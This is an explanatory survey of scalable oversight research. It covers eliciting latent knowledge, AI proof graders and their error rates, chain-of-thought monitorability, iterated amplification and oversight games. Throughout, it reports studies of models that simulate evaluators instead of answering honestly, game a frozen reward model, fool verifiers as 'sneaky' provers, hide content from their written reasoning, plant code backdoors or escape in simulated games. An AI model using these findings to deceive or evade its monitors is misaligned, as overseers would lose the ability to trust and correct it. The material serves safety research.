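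In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano argues that an overseer can learn to trust a method from its track record, without a theory of why it works. B could then accept Ramanujan's next conjecture as probably true. Christiano acknowledges that it is harder to interpret the method's intermediate steps and decide whether to trust what they imply about other questions.

### Can training make a model report what it knows?

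If B cannot work out what A knows, it could ask A, but this helps only if A answers honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines how to train a system to answer honestly. The aim is a "direct translator", which reports what the system itself has concluded. Training might instead produce a "human simulator", which reports what a person with limited evidence would conclude. The two give the same answers whenever the person would be right.

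Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this worry. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. In one example, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the training data fit two policies equally well. The agent could report whether the code is correct, or it could predict what the engineer would say. The policies differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

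The theorem covers any evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not distinguish among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every optimal agent is a simulator, because reproducing the mistakes earns more reward than answering honestly.

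A more capable evaluator makes fewer mistakes, so simulators and honest agents differ in fewer situations, but the theorem applies if they differ in even one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a simulator is, and it doesn't rule out training methods that favor one type of agent over the other, for example because they use information about the agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. It is unclear what an honest answer would be if the agent's concepts had no human equivalents.

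*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, including each evaluator's quality in the model's input, and then using the model as if the evaluator were ideal. No real evaluator is ideal, so the method relies on the model extrapolating correctly from the evaluators it encountered in training. The theorem shows that good behaviour in training cannot guarantee correct extrapolation.

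Other researchers look for knowledge inside the model. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding it in 78.3 percent of cases in which a model's answer was wrong or evasive. This could help an overseer look for problems, but the method missed more than a fifth of cases, so a search that finds nothing cannot certify that the knowledge is absent.

### What retraining does

Dominance has to hold for every quantity, so A can end it by learning a single fact. Suppose A drafts treatment plans and B dominates it. A hospital then retrains A on its own records, and A learns that patients there have reacted badly to one batch of a drug. B may still be better at medicine in general, but an observer who sees the two disagree about that drug now has a reason to believe A. Making B larger would not necessarily help. Giving B the hospital's records might, although B could still miss a pattern that A found in them.

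Losing knowledge is less of a problem. Suppose a simple calculation could produce all of a compressed model's estimates from the original's. Then anything the observer learns about the compressed model's estimates is also a fact about the original's, so an overseer that dominated the original would also dominate the compressed model. Real compression may not meet this condition exactly, and developers often train the compressed model further afterwards.

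Compression can also make a model misleading to inspect. In *nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger imagines replacing a deceptive system with a table that lists the same output for every input. The table does no reasoning, so an overseer who examined only its workings would find no deception, even though its outputs would be just as harmful. Hubinger thinks something similar could happen through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Christiano agrees that the overseer has to dominate the process that produced the table. Recertifying a retrained model may therefore require its training data and the model it learned from, as well as its new weights.

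Christiano is more optimistic about a system that redesigns its own methods through reasoning. If B already understands why the system expects a new method to work, B can trust the method for the same reason. He worries more about methods found by training that work but come with no explanation for B to follow.

Another question is whether tools for reading a model still work after it is retrained. *Activation Oracles* (2025) studies language models that answer questions about another model's activations, the values it computes internally. These oracles could identify knowledge that fine-tuning had added to a model, although they had not been trained on any fine-tuned models. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle's answers identified both the goal and the word.

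*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the oracle itself can create blind spots for particular concepts. The oracle may then fail to mention a concept that the model's activations represent. Developers who change either the model or the oracle would need to test the pair again, for instance on knowledge they have deliberately added to the model.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built tests of this kind in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it, such as the fact that the user is a woman. An AI auditor then tried various techniques to discover it. The most effective techniques in every setting used only the models' text, so access to a model's internals was not always an advantage. The researchers could score the auditor because they had chosen the secrets, but an overseer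 has no such list of what a model learns in ordinary retraining.

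## How well do AI models find errors in written reasoning?

An overseer that cannot find out everything a system knows can still read the system's argument for its answer. Developers increasingly use a second language model to judge this argument. The first model is the writer, and the second, which acts as the verifier, is the grader. Ordinary language has no proof-checking kernel to reject invalid steps, so the grader may accept a flawed argument (a false acceptance) or reject a sound one (a false alarm).

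### Answers, steps and whole proofs

The easiest way to grade is to compare the writer's final answer with a known one, but this can reward bad reasoning. A model asked to simplify 16/64 could cross out the two sixes and get the right answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 13/36 into 1/6.

A grader can instead judge each step in turn. Lightman and colleagues trained such a grader in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using human labels for each step up to the first error. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests how well models do this on 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the model must find the earliest wrong step or confirm that there is none. A grader that compared only final answers would approve every solution with a correct one, but annotators found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of these solutions in the easiest of the four problem sets and in 51.8 percent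 in the hardest.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models trained specifically to score reasoning steps generally did poorly on the harder problems in ProcessBench, and that general models prompted to criticise each step often did better.

Because labelling steps by hand is slow, *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs without human annotators. In an audit, a judge disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct. The error labels were less reliable. Of 30 steps labelled as mathematical errors, the judge considered 13 sound. Most of those 13 had received the label because their Lean versions failed for technical reasons.

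The third method is to give one verdict on a whole proof, because the first error is often not the important one. A proof might use the wrong letter in its second line, which a reader can easily fix, but assume its own conclusion in the ninth. It might also omit a case, so that every written step is correct but the proof is incomplete.

### Checking the grader's reasons

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for whole proofs. It lists the problems it finds, then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way. In training, the grader's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.

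A grader can earn the full reward by giving 0 to a proof that deserves 0, even if the error it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented error could reduce the reward to 0. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the grader for raising them, so they are weaker evidence than expert ratings would be.

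Confirming an error that someone has pointed out is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The grader analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every problem it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1, the highest score. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in quality checks its labels agreed well with expert judgements. However, if every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof still receives a 1, and the next grader learns to accept such proofs.

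The same research found that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues reduced this tendency by also rewarding the writer for accurate self-assessment. Their final model both wrote and graded proofs, and revised its best attempts until one passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. Experts gave its proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human contestant scored 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks. This is good evidence that repeated grading helps a model choose among its own proofs, at least on competition problems, but it doesn't show how often flawed proofs would pass.

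### How many flawed proofs get through?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) measured both kinds of mistake by having eleven models grade 888 AI-written proofs of university-level mathematics that experts had already judged. The table gives the error rates of five of these models and their scores when proving undergraduate problems themselves.

| Grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Own proving score |
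|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 46.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 59.0 |

When grading proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b had almost the same error rates, although Opus scored nearly three times as high at writing proofs. GPT-5.5 was a much stricter grader. Kong and colleagues examined 95 sound proofs that it rejected and found that it had been too strict in 94 cases, for example by treating a customary omission as a serious fault.

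Some correct verdicts also rested on bad reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of the flawed proofs, but it both rejected them and correctly explained what was wrong in only 55.1 percent of cases. Someone who wants to repair a proof, or to learn how reliable its writer is, needs the right explanation as well as the right verdict.

These rates are probably worse than they would be for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a grader's repeated verdicts disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then. But graders in other tests have made many mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites one model that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong solutions on a standard set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. Another accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong solutions in its test but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

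Requiring several models to approve a proof can reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems, with a correct solution for comparison. By majority vote, the models accepted about 16 percent of the flawed proofs and rejected 9 percent of the sound ones. Requiring all three to approve lowered false acceptances to about 7 percent but raised false rejections to 22 percent. About one in seven proofs accepted under this stricter rule was still flawed, because nearly two-thirds of the 1,000 proofs were flawed.

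*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch more errors without more false alarms. The system splits a proof into pieces, proposes possible errors in each, judges every proposed error separately, and rejects the proof if it confirms a serious one. In a test on research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b both proposed and judged the errors, and at most 5 percent false alarms were allowed. The system rejected 58.0 percent of the flawed proofs, whereas a vote among 16 ordinary verdicts from the same model rejected 35.9 percent. Extra training for the judge raised the system's figure to 62.3 percent. On problems from the Putnam competition, the vote rejected 38.4 percent of flawed proofs, the system 70.4 percent, and the system with the extra training 89.6 percent. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the test proofs themselves,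 so results on new proofs may be somewhat worse.

They also ran the system with more capable models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. The system found mathematical mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed a mistake that the system found in a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years.

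A grader's criticism is easier to rely on than its approval, because a mathematician can check the step it criticizes. If the grader finds no errors, the mathematician can only use the grader's error rate to judge whether the proof is correct.

### Does the grader need to be stronger than the writer?

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares four small open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders of competition proofs, without giving them a correct solution to consult. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini. Nearly all of the difference came from the small models accepting flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average. The rates of rejecting sound proofs differed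 by only 1.1 points.

The small models often failed by repeating the writer's faulty reasoning and approving it, or by supplying a missing argument themselves and giving the writer credit for it. Naik and colleagues countered this with eight sets of instructions, such as checking each use of a theorem or looking for the first unjustified step. They ran one set five times and the other seven once each, and accepted a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, higher than the large models achieved there, so much of the small model's disadvantage came from how people used it.

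Training can improve error detection even more. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and accepted a proof only if all eight separate runs approved it. On 94 proofs not used in training, this grader accepted 15.0 percent of the flawed ones and rejected 20.6 percent of the sound ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 20.0 percent of the flawed proofs and rejected 36.8 percent of the sound ones, although it is much better at writing proofs.

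On 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used to test both proving and grading, the models that proved more problems also tended to reject more flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). But these models also tended to accept fewer sound proofs, and the correlation between proving ability and overall grading skill was only 0.21.

Models also tend to miss more errors when the writer is stronger. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models grade one another's solutions to problems with known answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger writer. Weak writers often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, whereas a strong writer is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. Using a better grader helped only partly,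 because GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter model also shrank as the writers improved.

False alarms depended more on how hard the problem was. Graders tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1 percent of the false alarms they examined on hard problems.

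A grader can also be a copy of the model that wrote the reasoning. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a model that attempted 200 randomly chosen conjectures and proposed 125 proofs and counterexamples over three rounds. A fresh copy of the model then checked them, approving 80 to 85 percent of those from the first two rounds and all from the third. Experts did not review the results, so it is unclear how many approvals were right. The copy has the same training as the original and may overlook the same errors, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent grader's.

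### The same grader after the writer changes

Suppose a grader accepts 5 percent of flawed proofs and rejects 5 percent of sound ones. An AI model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are flawed. The grader accepts 5 of the flawed proofs and 855 of the 900 sound ones, so 5 of the 860 accepted proofs, or 0.6 percent, are flawed. The model's owner then compresses it, and 400 of its next 1,000 proofs are flawed. The grader now accepts 20 flawed proofs and 570 sound ones, so 3.4 percent of the accepted proofs are flawed. The grader's error rates are the same as before, but its approvals are almost six times as likely to be wrong.

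In general, if a share f of the proofs are flawed, and the grader misses a share m of these and rejects a share a of the sound ones, then the flawed share of the accepted proofs is

fm / (fm + (1 − f)(1 − a)).

In this example, the owner would have some warning, because the grader's rejections would rise from 140 to 410 per 1,000 proofs. But that rise depends on the miss rate staying at 5 percent. If the modified writer's errors were so hard to spot that the grader missed 80 percent of them, the grader would accept 320 flawed proofs and 570 sound ones and reject only 110. More than a third of the accepted proofs would be flawed, yet the writer would appear to have improved because rejections had fallen from 140 to 110.

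Training a writer to please a particular grader could have this effect, since every flawed argument that passes earns a reward. In an early study of the problem, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues repeatedly trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained provers to convince the verifiers, "helpful" ones with correct solutions and "sneaky" ones with incorrect solutions. As training went on, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifiers became harder to fool.

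Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, although the sneaky prover had learned to deceive the small verifier rather than people. Training with a small verifier thus made correct solutions easier for people to check, which is encouraging for developers who want clear explanations. But even a human reader's error rate does not carry over from one writer to another.

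To certify the grader again after the writer changes, its owner needs new proofs from the modified writer and reliable judgements of whether they are correct. If the grader rejects all of 59 randomly chosen flawed proofs, the owner can be 95 percent confident that the grader misses fewer than 5 percent of that writer's flawed proofs. Finding those 59 flawed proofs without relying on the grader may take experts many hours.

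### Does the text show how the model reached its answer?

A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But an overseer may also want to use the written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer, for instance to judge whether it will reason well on other questions. The written reasoning then has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

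Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes three things an overseer might want to learn from it, including influence (why the model gave its answer) and process (which steps it took). Suppose a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's income. If changing only the postcode reverses the decision, the postcode influenced it, and an explanation that omits the postcode is incomplete even if everything it says about income is true.

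*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, uses interventions like this as one of three kinds of test, alongside tests of process and of properties of the outcome. The tests measure how well a monitor, usually another model, can predict something about a model's behaviour. Written reasoning can help the monitor even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs.

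One reason to take a model's written reasoning seriously is that the model may be unable to solve a hard problem without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. An overseer could assume that an earlier model needed its written steps to solve a 20-minute problem, but can't assume this about GPT-6 Astra.

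Training affects how much a model's written reasoning reveals. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing out the steps and how well they control what their written reasoning contains, which is called controllability. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could solve more problems without written steps, and some changes of architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

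In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and that further training after the initial stage quickly reduced that control. The newer study is less reassuring because it found that some kinds of further training can increase it, so a developer can't assume that an earlier measurement still holds after a change in the training method. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that written reasoning becomes less informative when developers train a model on a reward that doesn't properly capture what they want.

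*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The models in these tests were explicitly told to leave content out, so the results don't establish how often models do so in ordinary use.

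## Can each generation of overseers certify the next?

A grader's error rate can change whenever the writer changes, so a developer who keeps improving a model also has to keep improving whatever checks it. Iterated amplification is a plan for doing both together. A person who consults many copies of a model works more slowly than the model alone but should give better answers, and developers can use those answers to train the next model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, repeat the following round many times:

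1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train the model to give the team's final answers directly, without the person or the subquestions.
4. Copies of the improved model join the team, which can now answer harder questions.

The team oversees the model in training, which is its successor. The successor is faster than the team but usually a little less accurate, because it only imitates the team's answers. The overseer should therefore be stronger than its successor in every round, even if the last model is far more capable than the person who started the process.

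### One question, worked through

One task Christiano and colleagues used involves a rule that sends each item on a list to another item. For example, the rule might send 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 5 and 5 back to 1. The task is to find where someone who starts at 1 ends up after 13 steps. The person in the team can look up single steps but doesn't want to look up 13 of them.

In the first round, the model is untrained, so the person answers three-step questions alone. Three steps from 1 lead through 3 and 6 to 2. The model learns to give immediate answers to questions like this.

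In the second round, the person can answer a six-step question by asking two copies of the model a three-step question each. The first copy's answer is that three steps from 1 lead to 2, and the second's is that three steps from 2 lead to 3, so six steps from 1 lead to 3. The model learns to answer six-step questions too.

In the third round, the person divides 13 steps into six, six and one. One copy reports that six steps from 1 lead to 3, and another reports that six steps from 3 lead to 6. The person looks up the last step, from 6 to 2, so the answer is 2.

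By now the person sees only two short answers and one lookup. The copies no longer work through three-step questions, so the person cannot see where a wrong six-step answer came from. If each copy is right 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 98 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues observed this kind of loss. At each level of difficulty, the team was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level below, and the model was always less accurate than the team it imitated.

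The experiment covered five such tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network. A program that knew how to divide each question took the person's place, and a second model learned to imitate the program. This took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Models trained with iterated amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as those trained the ordinary way, but used about twice as much computation per question. The experiment showed that the process can work without an answer key, but not that people can divide realistic questions this way.

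Christiano and colleagues give the realistic example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The person might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Somebody still has to decide how much disruption a better service is worth. The model is supposed to learn such value judgements from how the person combines the answers.

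### Judging instead of answering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a related method called recursive reward modelling. In reward modelling, a person judges a system's work, another model learns to predict those judgements, and the system trains to get high predicted scores. In the recursive version, each trained system helps the person judge the next one. For example, if the next system writes fantasy novels, earlier systems could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so that the person could score a novel without reading all of it.

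The team in Christiano and colleagues' experiments had to answer the question itself, whereas in recursive reward modelling it only has to judge the successor's work, so no member needs to be able to write a good novel. The successor can therefore become better than the team at the task. But this works only if judging is easier than doing and the team judges everything that matters. If no helper checks for plagiarism, for example, training may favour plagiarised novels. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system could list what to judge while another looks for omissions.

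Leike and colleagues also describe how a judge that stays the same can fail as the system it judges keeps learning. Researchers froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent with it. The agent's predicted score rose while its actual score fell sharply. They therefore recommend collecting new human feedback throughout training. However, people do a smaller share of the judging with each generation, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no research on extending human oversight to the volume of work that automated AI research would produce.

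### Every successor needs a new check

Training changes the model, so evidence that the old model was reliable doesn't show that the new one is. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of iterated amplification in which a team using copies of the model examines the model whenever it changes. A flaw in the model could therefore also affect the examination. The team also needs access to whatever the model knows, a condition Christiano calls ascription universality.

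A simple check is to ask the successor and the team that trained it the same randomly chosen questions. But they could agree on a wrong answer, and the next team may ask its copies subquestions quite different from the test questions. Even if the successor and the team agree on the requested task, the successor could also do things nobody requested. For example, a program that solves a Rubik's Cube could pass every test of its solutions while sending out phone signals that nobody thought to look for.

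*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tests successor models by making the best candidate for each new generation compete with the current one. To train the next generation, groups of models generate examples, and an automatic check selects the ones worth learning from. On one benchmark, the check accepts an answer if at least three of four copies of the original model give it when they can see every fact, so the check's advantage there comes from information rather than a larger model.

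The researchers identified two risks over longer sequences. Each generation may learn less than the one before, and a noisy test may approve a candidate that is no better than its predecessor. Suppose developers test 20 candidates that are exactly as good as the current model, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing better by luck. If the results are independent, at least one will appear better 64 percent of the time. A fresh test of the winner would catch most of these mistakes.

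The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends that developers also retest their methods of control across successive generations. For example, they should check whether a correction to one model still works in models that inherit its data or memory, and whether they can still stop the system after it changes how it improves itself.

### What ten rounds add up to

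Leike and colleagues compare the argument for trusting a chain of successors to mathematical induction. If the first generation is trustworthy, and every trustworthy generation produces a trustworthy successor, then every generation is trustworthy. This works only if the second condition holds without exception. If each round succeeds 99 percent of the time and the rounds are independent, the probability that ten rounds all succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. For 100 rounds, it is about 37 percent.

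A round can fail because the task doesn't divide well, because mistakes in the parts make the combined result wrong, or because training doesn't preserve the behaviour the team checked. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that subtasks can be underspecified or lose their context, and that it is still unclear which tasks people can usefully divide.

*ChainSWE* (2026) measured how mistakes carry over in programming by having AI agents fix several bugs in a row in the same software. Of 663 failures on the second or third bug, 318 (48 percent) disappeared when the earlier fixes were correct, so the agents' own earlier mistakes had caused them. The share rose from 43 percent for the second bug to 52 percent for the third. As a partial remedy, *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) suggests passing on only a subtask's answer and discarding the reasoning behind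 it. Errors in the discarded reasoning then can't affect other parts of the calculation, though a wrong answer still can.

Successive rounds are unlikely to be independent, since each model learns from the one before, but the overall risk still has a limit. If each round has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in ten rounds is at most 10 percent, however the failures are related. If the failures always occurred together, it would be only 1 percent.

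Shared blind spots do more harm by raising the failure rate of each round. Suppose a quarter of newly trained models have a serious flaw, two checkers each miss 20 percent of these flaws, and developers repair every flaw that either checker finds. If the checkers miss flaws independently, they both miss 4 percent, so a flawed model gets through in 1 percent of rounds. If they miss exactly the same flaws, one gets through in 5 percent of rounds. The chance that no flawed model gets through in ten independent rounds falls from 90 percent to 60 percent.

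Language models share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers, after allowing for agreement by chance. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of those from a Llama model that was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Successors that learn from their overseers' answers could resemble those overseers even more closely.

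Developers also need to know the failure rate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method that lets the user choose a target rate of misaligned behaviour. Copies of the small model GPT-5.4-mini oversaw the full GPT-5.4 on programming tasks. With a target of 5 percent, the actual rate was 7.1 percent with one overseer and 6.4 percent with two. That is fairly close for a single task, but if each round of a chain failed 7.1 percent of the time, ten independent rounds would all succeed only about 48 percent of the time.

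### Can voting stop the errors from growing?

Christiano's proposed remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several copies of a model into a system that fails less often than one copy. Three copies discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and they vote on the proposals. Suppose each copy fails independently with probability ε, and the vote produces a good answer whenever at least two copies work properly. The group then fails with probability

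3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³,

which is about 3ε² when ε is small. If ε is 1 percent, the group fails about 0.03 percent of the time.

Suppose a team asks ten subquestions, and one bad answer is enough to ruin the result. If it uses single copies that each fail 1 percent of the time, the team fails almost 10 percent of the time. With a vote on every subquestion, it fails about 0.3 percent of the time. If a successor inherits this rate, the next team fails about 0.03 percent of the time, so reliability improves with each round. But if the first copies fail 5 percent of the time, the first team fails about 7 percent of the time and the next about 13 percent. Voting can therefore make a long chain possible, but only if the first model is reliable enough.

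Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. For every move, the system asked a model repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of all the others. If a model is right with probability p and has only one possible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

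pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

When p is 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34 percent chance of completing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises this to about 99 percent. The system also discarded badly formatted answers, because bad formatting can be a sign of faulty reasoning. It completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models.

In this puzzle, the researchers had divided the task in advance, and the right move was always the model's most likely answer. Voting increases errors when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each of three copies independently gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time. Voting is also harder when there are many good answers. If 99 good plans and one bad one are equally likely, three copies may propose three different plans, and they need a way to recognise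 the bad one. A malicious copy that is much more capable than the others might persuade them to choose the bad plan. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses when dividing tasks and cross-checking the parts can bring errors close to zero, but its model doesn't cover agents that influence each other with persuasive mistakes.

### Critiques of critiques

An overseer might also find it easier to judge a criticism of an answer than to judge the answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 people and several sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others saw two answers, criticised them and gave their own. At a third level, participants compared two critiques, and at a fourth, they compared two of those comparisons.

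On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent for direct answers to 82.5, 90.6 and 93.75 percent at the higher levels, but each level also took more effort. When Wen and colleagues compared methods that took about the same total effort, a majority vote among direct answers reached 86 percent, and a vote among third-level judgements reached 91 percent. The fourth level beat the third-level vote by less than two questions out of 64, which means that much of the improvement came from extra effort.

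The participants also judged AI answers to harder mathematics questions. They got 44 percent right by themselves, compared with 63 percent for the model Qwen2.5-72B. Reading the model's answers raised their accuracy to 69 percent, and reading its critiques raised it to 70 percent. With the model's help, people were therefore more accurate than the model alone, but one more level of critique lowered their accuracy to 66 percent.

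Models gained much less from criticising themselves. On questions it often got wrong, the smaller Qwen2.5-14B chose the right answer 98.4 percent of the time after seeing two right answers, but only 1.1 percent of the time after seeing two wrong ones. Its later critiques did no better when both inputs were wrong. Extra levels of review by the same model are therefore unlikely to remove a mistake it makes consistently.

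### What does a stronger overseer gain?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study chains in which each overseer is weaker than the system it checks. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. To measure how oversight depends on ability, they use games between a Guard, which tries to detect or prevent bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it.

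In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among the players. In Debate, a judge tries to choose the right side. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a hidden flaw that the Houdini has put in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping. Engels and colleagues used up to 14 models in each game. They gave every model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

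1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and about a 91 percent chance when its rating is 400 points higher. These ratings were then compared with the models' general ability, measured by Elo scores on the public ranking Chatbot Arena. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a whole chain succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

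| Game | Guards with more general ability | Houdinis with more general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | much better | better | 13.5% |
| Debate | better | about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | slightly better | much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | better | about the same | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is hardly better than the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. All four figures are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart. The models also misbehaved because they were instructed to, and a model with its own reasons for misbehaving might behave differently.

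Shorter steps make each round easier for the Guard, but they require more rounds, all of which have to succeed. Suppose the last system is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and the game gives a Guard an 800-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. If both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of success with one step, 83 percent with two, 88 percent with five and 78 percent with 20. For games that strongly favour the Guard, Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps is roughly the gap in general ability times ln 10 / 400, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points. If the game favours the Houdini, a single step is usually best.

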